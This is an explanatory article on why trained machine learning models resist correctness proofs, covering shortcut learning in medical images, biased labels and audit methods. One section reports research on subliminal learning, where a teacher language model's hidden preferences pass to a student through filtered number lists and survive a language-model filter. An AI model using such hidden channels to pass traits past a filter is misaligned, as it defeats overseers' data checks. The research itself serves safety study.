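# Why it is hard to prove a trained machine learning model correct when its training data hold unknown attributes and biases

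## What a proof about a trained model requires

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. It grew out of research on program logic in the late 1960s, and makers of chips, operating systems and aircraft now use it where even a rare failure would have serious consequences. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes two examples from avionics. The tool Astrée checks programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow, and the compiler CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does.

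Machine learning models are programs too, but nobody writes the rule they use to turn an input into an answer. A training procedure derives that rule from examples. These models read medical scans, help steer cars and score loan applicants, and the people who depend on them would like guarantees like those for aircraft software. Researchers have provided such guarantees for some properties of some models. Proving that a model is correct in the ordinary sense is much harder, because the training examples contain attributes that nobody has catalogued and may misrepresent the world.

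### The form of the claim

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the claim about a system *f* as one formula:

for every input *x*: if P(*x*), then Q(*f*(*x*)).

P defines the inputs the claim covers, and Q is the condition the outputs must meet. Together they form the specification, the precise statement to prove.

A short emergency-braking program, for example, takes as inputs the distance *d* to an obstacle, in metres, and the car's speed *v*, in metres per second. The engineers know that the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs *v*²/16 metres to stop. Before anyone writes code, they write the requirement that, for every distance from 0 to 200 metres and every speed from 0 to 40 metres per second, the program must brake if *d* is at most *v*²/16 + 2. A programmer then writes a single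 rule, "brake if *d* is less than *v*²/16 + 5". The proof that the program meets the requirement takes one line, because any distance that is at most *v*²/16 + 2 is also less than *v*²/16 + 5.

That line covers infinitely many pairs of distance and speed, so a million successful tests, each covering one pair, would leave all the others unchecked. Verification tools usually search for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). If the tool proves that none exists, the property holds.

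The specification also includes assumptions about the environment. A deceleration of 8 metres per second squared assumes a dry road. On a wet road the same car might manage only 4, and at 30 metres per second it would then need 112.5 metres to stop, but the program does not brake until the obstacle is less than 61.25 metres away. The car would crash even though the proof is valid. Verification researchers therefore often state the environment as a separate part of the claim, so that anyone can see which conditions the proof depends on.

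A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. A sound but incomplete method can raise false alarms. Suppose a tool records only a variable's lowest and highest possible values. If the variable is always either 3 or 5, the tool records only the range from 3 to 5, so it cannot prove that the variable never equals 4. Rice's theorem rules out a fully automatic tool that settles every such question for every program, so toolmakers give up some automation, some generality or completeness. Urban and Miné treat soundness as the one thing a formal method must keep, though they note that a tool may be sound only for an idealised program, such as one that computes with exact real numbers where the actual machine rounds.

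### What training changes

In the most common kind of training, developers collect examples and label each one with the answer they take to be right, such as "dog" for a photograph, or "repaid" or "defaulted" for an old loan. They then choose a form for the model. Most verification research is about neural networks, which consist of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most widely used function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The training program repeatedly runs the examples through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

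All of that code can be short and free of bugs and still not show what the finished model does. In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for a University of York programme on autonomous systems, Khlaaf and Ryan explain that the design of a machine learning system fixes how it learns but not what it will learn, so an engineer cannot infer its behaviour from source code as they could with ordinary software. Analysing the code is still useful. When they ran a standard bug-finding tool on YOLO, a program that recognises objects in images, it reported memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights into the network. Fixing those faults makes the program more dependable but does not establish whether the network can recognise a pedestrian.

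*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, 0 or −1, and a line of algebra shows that the network computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97, which are typical of training. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it seems to compute the maximum with a slight error. But for −5 and −3, all three hidden neurons drop to zero and the network returns 0.07, although the larger input is −3.

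Exact claims about this opaque network can still be proved. One is that the output lies within 1 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. Each middle neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off the network reduces to a linear formula. Only three of the eight patterns matter in this range. Checking them one by one gives a largest error of 0.853, at inputs 10 and 0, so the claim is true for every pair in the range. If the range is extended to 100, the claim is false, because inputs 100 and 0 produce 107.9.

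Unreadable weights do not by themselves prevent a proof, because a trained network is fixed arithmetic that a prover can analyze. But they do make the proof require a lot of computation, since each additional neuron can double the number of patterns. This growth limits provers on large networks.

More importantly, the example was also easy because "the larger of two numbers" has a definition, which "dog" lacks. Bollig remarks that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. Khlaaf and Ryan similarly conclude that current proof methods suit well-specified systems, the ones a programmer could also have built in the traditional way, and do not carry over to the camera and laser-sensor systems of a self-driving car. People turn to machine learning largely because they have examples of right answers but no general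 rule for producing them. The labelled examples then serve as the specification, but they give the right answer for only a finite number of cases.

A specification need not be complete to be useful. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, has a neural-network version for which its engineers wrote nine properties. Under one of them, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies a similar method to models that predict how ground slides sideways in an earthquake. A prover checked the trained models against four physical rules and returned a concrete counterexample for each violation. The researchers then constrained training so that predictions could move in only one direction as certain inputs rose. A second round of proofs showed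 that this repaired one rule and left the other three broken. Such proofs do establish facts about trained models, but each property is only a necessary condition of good behaviour. A network could satisfy all nine of the aircraft properties and still give poor advice in situations that none of them describes.

### What comes in with the data

An attribute is any characteristic of a case that can influence the model, whether or not it has its own column in the data. Suppose a bank trains a model on its old loans, and the data have a column for salary but none for whether an applicant earns most of their money in summer. This second attribute may still show in the pattern of the applicant's account balances, and the model may respond to it. If the developers have not noticed it, it is an unlisted attribute. It may also be a shortcut, an attribute the model relies on that predicts the label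 in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

Training-data bias is a systematic difference between the training data and the cases or correct answers that the data should represent. The bank's records could be biased in several ways. The bank has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted, so the people it turned away are missing (selection). One branch may have entered late payments as defaults while the others did not, so identical borrowers have different labels (labelling). If no file records seasonal work, borrowers whose circumstances differ can look the same in the data (omission).

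Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in a model's training or test data and the mix it is used on. It can happen even when the original records have no faults, for example when the bank starts lending to self-employed people.

*Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, casts doubt on whether developers could read the data and list what is there. Part of the training set may be unavailable to the evaluator, or the set may be too large to review. Training examples can also interact in their effect on the model in ways that are hard to reason about.

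In *Trustworthy AI*, Jeannette Wing proposes including the data in the claim to be proved. Instead of the traditional claim that a system has a property in a given environment, she would prove that a model has a property given data D, which includes both the data available for training and testing and the unseen data on which the model will have to work. This makes assumptions about future cases explicit. However, Wing notes that the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model, in which case the proof assumes what it should test. She suggests checking the description of D by separate statistical methods, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and then refining it.

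Both suggestions still require a description of D, and nobody has an exact description of, for example, all the street scenes a car will encounter. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the usual substitute is to draw a small region around each training example and prove that the model has some property within those regions. The property is typically local robustness, which means that the model's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. If the training data leave out a group of applicants, the regions will generally leave out that group too.

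### Three questions, one of which a proof answers

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In the definitions that NIST takes over from the ISO 9000 standard, verification ensures that a product meets the requirements its designers received, and validation ensures that it meets the requirements of its intended use. With a trained model it helps to divide the matter further:

- Does the model meet the specification?
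- Does the specification express what people want?
- Do the data represent the world?

A formal proof answers only whether the model meets the specification.

Specifications can miss what people want even in simple cases. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns a row of zeros satisfies it. The missing condition is that the output contain the same numbers as the input. *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote by Shaw (2026), includes a more serious case that Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. The requirement for a computer-controlled chemical reactor read: "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve,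 the program left the valve open, and the reactor overheated. A proof that the program met the requirement as the programmers read it would have succeeded. Shaw adds that much of what people want from a system is tacit, so it reaches neither the written requirement nor a model's training data.

Suppose the bank has proved that its model never changes its decision when only the applicant's gender changes, and everyone agrees that this property is worth having. Suppose also that the clerks who recorded the training data marked late payments as defaults more readily for part-time workers, most of whom were women. The model will have learned a false connection between part-time work and default. The proof will still hold, but the model's predictions will be wrong for many of those women.

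*A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* (2026) goes further, claiming that learned parameters have no explicit requirements to meet, so their correctness can only be assessed statistically. This seems slightly too strong, since the range proof for Bollig's second network concerned learned weights and involved no statistics. The claim does hold for correctness as a whole on a task like recognising dogs, where there is no requirement to prove and developers can only measure how often the model agrees with the labels.

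AI systems have recently become good at writing proofs, which helps with part of the problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method in which a large AI model drafts a specification, a program or a proof, and a conventional checker accepts or rejects it. Trust then rests on the specification and the checker, while the AI model itself remains unverified. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this method to formalise 89 published algorithms for making language models faster or smaller, and the proof checker Lean confirmed every proof. They could prove, for instance, that certain methods of speeding up a model leave the distribution of its outputs exactly the same. They could not prove claims about the quality of the model's answers, because quality depends on statistics of the data that, they write, nobody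 fully understands, so they used benchmarks instead. A person also still had to confirm that each formal statement meant what the field means by it.

Proving a trained model correct is hard for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is the amount of computation required. NIST judges that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable, though faster provers or networks designed for easier analysis could make it feasible for larger models. The second is missing knowledge of which attributes shaped the model, how the data differ from the world, and exactly what the model should do. Unlimited computation would settle any precise claim about a finite ReLU network of the kind in Bollig's notes, however large, but it would not supply this knowledge.

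A proof that covers all possible inputs holds whatever attributes drive the model, including those nobody has listed. That is a considerable strength for a property like the one about approaching aircraft. However, unknown attributes make it hard to choose what to prove. A bank that does not know its model responds to seasonal earnings, for example, has no reason to write a property about them.

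## How training data pass on attributes nobody listed

A bank's model can come to depend on seasonal earnings even if nobody at the bank intended it, because the labels are the training program's only information about what the developers wanted. An attribute that merely correlates with the right answer can reduce the error on those labels as much as the attribute people would give as the reason for that answer.

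### Several rules can fit the same examples

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position. A rule based on outline would also have fitted the training pictures, and so would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People assume that the outline is what matters, but a network cannot learn that from these pictures.

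Training cannot determine which of two attributes a model uses if they always occur together in the training data. Let *a* be the attribute the developers intend the model to use and *b* one that accompanies it, each either 0 or 1, and let the model's score be *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. If *a* and *b* are equal in every training case, the score equals *a* whatever the value of *w*. A model that uses only the intended attribute (*w* = 1) and a model that ignores it (*w* = 0) then have the same error, both in training and on any test cases collected in the same way. Their scores differ only in cases where *a* and *b* differ.

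D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developers set aside before training. These models may behave differently in use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* notes that behaviour can vary even between training runs. The random starting weights can determine which rule a network learns. A proof about one trained network therefore does not carry over to another trained with the same code and data.

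Outside toy problems, two attributes rarely coincide perfectly, but a model can learn the wrong one if they usually occur together. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Cows mostly do stand on grass, so the pattern isn't a mistake in collecting the photographs, and a collection ten times as large would contain it too.

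Their most worrying example is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could combine this with the rate of pneumonia there. Researchers usually rate a diagnostic model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, and pneumonia appears in 30% of the scans from one and 2% from the other, a model that gives all the first hospital's scans one high score and all the second's one low score has an AUC of 0.76. It achieves this without any information about the patients' lungs, and its AUC within either hospital is 0.5.

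### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believed that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can predict it. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social, not biological, category. On chest X-rays from hospital systems that had supplied no training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

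To find out what the networks were responding to, the team then tested whether known differences between patient groups could predict race without the image, and degraded the images to see when the prediction would fail.

| Information available to the model | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
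| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | about 0.95 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

None of the candidate explanations allowed predictions nearly as accurate as those from the full images. Models kept much of their performance after a filter removed the coarse structure and left pictures that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. They usually predicted almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. Predictions stayed accurate when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. Gichoya and colleagues could not name any feature that accounted for the result.

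Race was harder to predict from heart ultrasound. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on about 530,000 videos from two medical centres. The networks predicted sex and age well. But a network trained at Stanford predicted race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71 at the other centre, Cedars-Sinai, and networks trained on the standard four-chamber view at Cedars-Sinai reached 0.54 to 0.60. A simple statistical model that used only the patients' other illnesses reached 0.62.

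Duffy and colleagues suspected that their networks were detecting confounders, characteristics that differ between the groups for other reasons. To test this, they changed the mix of patients in the training data. With sex evenly matched, the AUC for "race" was 0.57. When they selected patients so that nearly all the white patients were men and nearly all the others were women, it rose towards 0.84, the network's AUC for sex. A similar imbalance in age raised it towards 0.85. The network could therefore appear to recognise race when it was recognising sex or age.

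The ultrasound result does not refute the X-ray result, since the images differ and Duffy and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of scan, but it does limit what the X-ray tests can rule out. Gichoya and colleagues tested a list of confounders, and they acknowledge that the cause may be one not on the list or a combination of many weak ones. In both studies, however, the networks obtained information about patients from images that did not explicitly list it.

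A diagnostic model may contain information about race without using it. Gichoya and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, kept all but its last layer, and found that a new last layer could predict race from the features the other layers produced. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that this shows only that the information is present. The original last layer may weight those features so that race has no effect on the diagnosis.

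They also examined why such models make different errors for different groups. On two large X-ray collections, their models wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% and 25% of Black patients who did have a finding, against a target of 20%. After they resampled the test sets so that racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and similar rates of disease, these figures fell to 20% and 21%. Most of that gap therefore came from the make-up of the test sets. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In one resampled collection, the model detected 78% of cases in white patients and 72% in Black patients.

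### Scanners, hospitals and surgical tools

Better evidence that a model uses an attribute comes from changing the association between the attribute and the label and measuring how the model's errors change. In an early warning from orthopaedics, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reported that a network for reading hip X-rays drew on facts about the patient and the process of care, including the scanner. Such facts can help predict a fracture for reasons unrelated to bone. For example, if staff send suspected fractures to one particular machine, a model can infer their suspicion from the traces that machine leaves in the image. Yapıcı (2026), in *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, cites the study to warn that a high AUC need not reflect clinically meaningful reasoning.

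A network can tell machines apart even when they differ only slightly. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of light into tissue and records the resulting sound. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of the same model and found that each left its own pattern of noise, laser energy and sensor faults. They removed as much of these patterns as they could with a five-step correction, but a network could still tell two of the machines apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. Given patches of tissue only 3 millimetres square, recorded at several wavelengths of light, it reached an AUC of 0.98.

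They then trained networks on a harder task, detecting peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries of the legs, from images of 295 people taken on those two machines. The AUC was about 0.77. When healthy and ill people were evenly spread over the machines, the networks performed about equally well on both. When the researchers selected the data so that illness and machine were correlated, the networks began to use the machine to predict illness. The bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25. If each machine supplies half the images and half of all the people are ill, that corresponds to 62.5% ill people on one machine and 37.5% on the other, an imbalance that could easily arise when two clinics pool their records. At a correlation of 1, the networks relied on the machine alone. The two machines were different versions, so part of the effect may come from that rather than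 from ordinary variation between identical devices.

Microscope slides also carry traces of the hospital that produced them. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. In one run, they excluded one medical centre's slides from the training data and then tested the network on that centre's samples. It misclassified 48 of 256 adenocarcinoma samples (19%) and 149 of 257 squamous samples. When they added the centre's squamous slides to the training data, but not its adenocarcinoma slides, errors on the same adenocarcinoma samples rose to 198 (77%), while errors on the squamous samples fell to 2. The network had apparently learned to classify slides as squamous whenever they carried the centre's traces.

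The size of this effect varied widely. With the same type of network and the same centre, leaving out one cancer type raised the average error rate on it over five runs from 10% to 57%, while leaving out the other raised its error rate only from 63% to 70%. The experiment measures how readily a network learns a hospital's signature when the training data are extremely imbalanced, and existing cancer models trained on better-balanced slides may depend on such signatures much less.

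Collecting data from many places can help with hospital signatures, but it fails when people everywhere have the same habit. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied networks that mark safe and dangerous places to cut during keyhole removal of the gallbladder. Their 2,627 images came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, but surgeons in all of them tend to hold their instruments and point the light at the place where they are about to cut, which is usually safe.

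To see whether this mattered, the team compared the network's markings on pairs of video frames in which almost nothing but the instruments had moved. The agreement between markings averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical, and fell to 0.67 in the worst of 23 clips. Adding simulated light inside the zone marked safe changed 5% of the "dangerous" pixels to "safe". Retraining the network on images with instruments pasted in at random positions raised the average agreement to 0.91. Training with random changes of light reduced the share of pixels that switched from "dangerous" to "safe" to 1.5%.

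Accuracy on the ordinary test images hardly changed after this retraining. The test images reflected the same habits as the training images, so a network that relied on the instruments' positions lost no accuracy, and a standard test could not have revealed the improvement. The retraining should matter most with inexperienced surgeons, who may hold an instrument in the wrong place, but Protserov and colleagues have not yet tested their networks on such operations.

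These cases show that even a list of attributes drawn up by specialists can be incomplete in ways that change a model's answers. They cannot show how common the problem is, because researchers chose them on suspicion of a shortcut, and several created the correlation themselves to study it. The wider literature does not give a rate either. Yapıcı's review of 73 papers lists limited testing on data from outside institutions among the common obstacles to clinical use, and without such tests many shortcuts would go unnoticed.

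### Labels that record the wrong quantity

In the examples so far, the label was right but the model predicted it in an unintended way. A model can also predict its label well when the label is a poor stand-in for what people want to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. American health systems wanted to give extra care to the patients with the greatest medical need, but the commercial program they used to choose patients predicted how much each person's care would cost.

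Unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. The program used predicted cost to estimate need, which looked reasonable because the two usually rise together. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost, so the program missed many Black patients who needed help, even though it did not take race as an input.

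When labels are biased, a model that fits them more closely also reproduces more of the bias. Suppose two patients both need treatment worth $10,000 a year. One receives all of it, and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, receives $6,000 worth. A model that predicts $10,000 and $6,000 makes no error on the recorded labels. To do so, it has to use some attribute associated with poor access, such as a history of few appointments, as a sign of low need. New data from another hospital would not expose the mistake if that hospital also recorded cost and had the same inequality. A proof that the score never depends on a "race" input would not expose it either, because the model had no such input. The error becomes visible only when someone compares the predictions with a separate measure of health.

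### Traits that pass between language models

Developers now often train language models on text written by other models. An attribute can then pass from one model to another even when a reader would find no trace of it in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in July 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. They then train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls, but it often names the owl when asked for its favourite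 animal, and it also mentions owls in answers to everyday questions.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and a later team reproduced it in Google's Gemma 3. The title refers to low-rank adaptation, a common and inexpensive form of training that lets each block of weights change only in a few directions. Feng and colleagues confirm that the training method strongly affects the result. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student named the cat 3% of the time if all its weights had been free to change, and 87% of the time under the tightest low-rank restriction. But they reject low-rank training as the cause, because unrestricted training also passed on the preference when the student had far more lists to learn from.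 Restrictions of this kind are a standard way to keep a model close to its original behaviour, so a developer might well adopt them as a precaution.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models to look for the information in the numbers that passes on a teacher's bias. They counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so that neither the order of the numbers nor their relation to the question carried any information. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia family of models, and 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. Earlier experiments on larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal is not always in the same feature of the lists. An inspector listing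 this attribute would have to describe it as something like "slightly too many answers beginning with certain numbers", and would have no reason to connect it with owls.

Stricter filtering has not solved the problem. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and both fixed rules and a second language model remove every answer that refers to the teacher's preference. The second model is told which preference to look for and to flag even subtle signs of it. Feng and colleagues report that the preference still passes to the student. But later work found that, in this variant, faint traces of meaning survive the filter and that people and language models can often spot them, so a better filter might catch more.

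According to Cloud and colleagues, the effect arises because the teacher and student start from the same model. In a simplified version of their argument, training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount *δ* from those of the original model. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* gives how strongly each output responds to each weight. If a student starts from the original weights and takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jδ*. The scalar product of that direction with *δ* is |*Jδ*|², which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at right angles to that direction, whether the inputs concern owls or numbers. The argument does not apply to a student with different starting weights, because its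 *J* is different.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation for teachers that were instructed to have a preference. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's output builds that shift into the student. Consistent with this, the researchers could not make a model favour certain animals, including raccoons and giraffes, by adding such a shift directly, and preferences for those animals did not pass to students either. The directions also worked best on text from the model they came from.

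A test with a practical skill supports the claim that teacher and student must share a base model for an attribute to pass between them. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters in words wrote answers to general instructions. Training on these answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A student with a different base model reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student whose teacher had no special training. The student with the different base model was able to learn the skill, since direct training took it to 80.9%.

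Tang and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its base model, but the effect is much weaker. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any comparison student had. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points, although one student gained 61. Between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

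Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, and the more detailed ones use models far smaller than commercial systems. The effects can still appear in output very different from the training text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on number lists as the part of an image generator that interprets the user's request. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often, but did not use the teacher's favourite colours or styles more often.

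The origin of training data therefore matters as well as their content to anyone who has to account for them. Knowing which model generated the data, and what preferences that model has, may still not be enough. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that described a fondness for bears. Teachers trained on documents with this description at the beginning showed about as strong a preference for bears as those trained on documents with it at the end, but they passed on much less of the preference.

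## Searching the model and its data for unlisted attributes

Developers can search for attributes that nobody has listed. They would normally start with the data, which take the least effort to search, and then examine the model's errors, its internal activity and the training examples that influenced particular answers.

### Inspecting the data

An engineer can first check the documentation for who collected the cases, when and on what equipment, who labelled them, and which ones were excluded. The engineer can then count how often each label occurs for each source, which takes minutes and needs no model. In the example of two hospitals with 1,000 scans each, and pneumonia in 30% of one set and 2% of the other, the correlation between hospital and label is 0.38. The networks that Bender and colleagues trained began to use the machine to predict illness at a correlation of 0.25, so a correlation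 of 0.38 would be reason enough to investigate.

Counting requires a column for the hospital. There is nothing to count if someone deleted the hospital names to protect privacy, or if the real difference is between portable and fixed scanners and nobody recorded which was used.

Engineers can also check the cases themselves for copies and wrong labels. Software can find exact copies by comparing files and near copies by measuring similarity. Copies matter because fifty copies of one photograph weigh as much in training as fifty different photographs, and because a model can get a test case right from memory if a copy of it was in the training data. To find wrong labels, engineers train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels of the rest, and review the cases where it confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one.

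This second check is good at finding scattered labelling errors but poor at finding consistent ones. Suppose one branch of the bank entered every late payment as a default. A model that can recognise the branch's customers will learn to predict those wrong labels, so the check will not flag them for review.

### Grouping the errors

Engineers can run a trained model on test cases and look for what its mistakes have in common. Slice discovery automates this. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes methods such as GEORGE and Domino, which cluster embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents each case internally, to find hidden groups on which the model makes systematic errors. A person then looks through a cluster and tries to name what its members share. For example, if a pneumonia model gives low scores to everyone at the second hospital, it misses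 all 20 ill patients there. Someone who sees those 20 scans together may notice the hospital's metal token on each of them.

However, the group has to stand out in the embeddings. Cajas and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic embeddings of 128 numbers each and shifted a few of the numbers for one of two groups. A clustering detector found the difference in none of ten runs when the shift was 0.2 standard deviations, in half at 0.5, and in all at 0.8. The test included no model errors, but slice discovery also depends on clustering embeddings.

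Clusters can also look bad by chance. If a model has an error rate of 5% everywhere, and an engineer divides 4,000 test cases into 200 clusters of 20, about three clusters will have an error rate of 20% or more. The engineer needs fresh cases to tell these clusters from real failures.

More fundamentally, the method can only group errors that the test reveals. It therefore misses shortcuts that also hold in the test data, and wrong labels that the model has learned to reproduce.

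### Looking inside the model

Engineers with access to a network's internal activity can look for odd reasoning even where its answers are right. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to images of skin, the gut and the chest, and to recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In one experiment, the researchers pasted a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, into some of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, but into none of the other pictures. A network trained on this collection had an accuracy of 0.87 on ordinary test images. Its accuracy fell to 0.28 when the researchers pasted the circle into test images of every class.

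They searched for such shortcuts by working backwards from the network's output, dividing it among the neurons of each layer and finally among the pixels. This gives each image a profile of how much each neuron and pixel contributed to its classification. Clustering the melanoma images by their pixel profiles found the group with the black circle, which is always in the same place, but missed the images with a ruler, because rulers can lie anywhere in an image. Clustering by the profiles of neurons in a deeper layer found both groups. A related search, which grouped neurons instead of images, found neurons that responded to white hair and to a bluish tint.

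Researchers need only a few examples of an artefact to search for more. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to separate the network's internal activity on images with a ruler from its activity on images without one. The classifier gives a direction *h*, and each image *x* gets the score *h*ᵀ*a*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is the activity in the chosen layer. Among the images labelled as free of rulers, some of the highest-scoring ones contained a ruler that human annotators had missed. The researchers also found missed pacemakers in chest X-rays this way.

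Much of this search is for unusual behaviour, so it can miss a shortcut that the model uses most of the time. A timestamp pasted into images of the gut and static added to heart recordings did not clearly stand out as outliers, so Pahde and colleagues recommend also examining the model's typical strategies. A medical expert still has to judge every finding, because rare reasoning may be sound. The researchers found every artefact they considered with at least one method, but they had planted some and knew of others from earlier work. Someone who does not know what to expect would find it harder to choose the method and recognise the result.

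The more common approach is to choose an attribute and test whether the embeddings contain it. Cajas and colleagues compared 13 detectors of this general kind on chest X-rays. One is the probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the embedding. Probes detected patients' sex but not their race. Several other detectors did detect race, and Gichoya and colleagues had already shown that networks can predict it from such images. An audit that used only probes would therefore have missed the information about race in these embeddings.

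Using more detectors brings false alarms. Three of the 13 reported a difference every time, even on random data with none. Of the other ten, three or four flagged race in the larger comparison of seven networks. On artificial data, where 12 of the detectors could run, false alarms disappeared when Cajas and colleagues required at least seven to agree. But only five responded to a planted shift of 0.2 standard deviations, so requiring seven would miss a weak shortcut.

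These tests also require each case to be labelled for the attribute. The bank could run them for seasonal earnings only after it suspected seasonal earnings and identified the customers who had them. A positive result would show that the information is present, but as Glocker and colleagues pointed out, this does not mean that the model uses it.

### Tracing answers to training examples

If the bank's model makes one strange decision, the engineers can ask which old loans led to it. The direct method is to remove a loan, retrain, and see whether the decision changes, but this takes one training run per loan. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. For a model trained on *n* examples, removing example *z* changes the loss on a test case *t* (the measure of error that training reduces) by approximately

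(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇*L* is the rate at which the loss on a case changes with each weight, and the matrix *H* describes the curvature of the average training loss around the trained weights. The estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the removal changes the weights only slightly.

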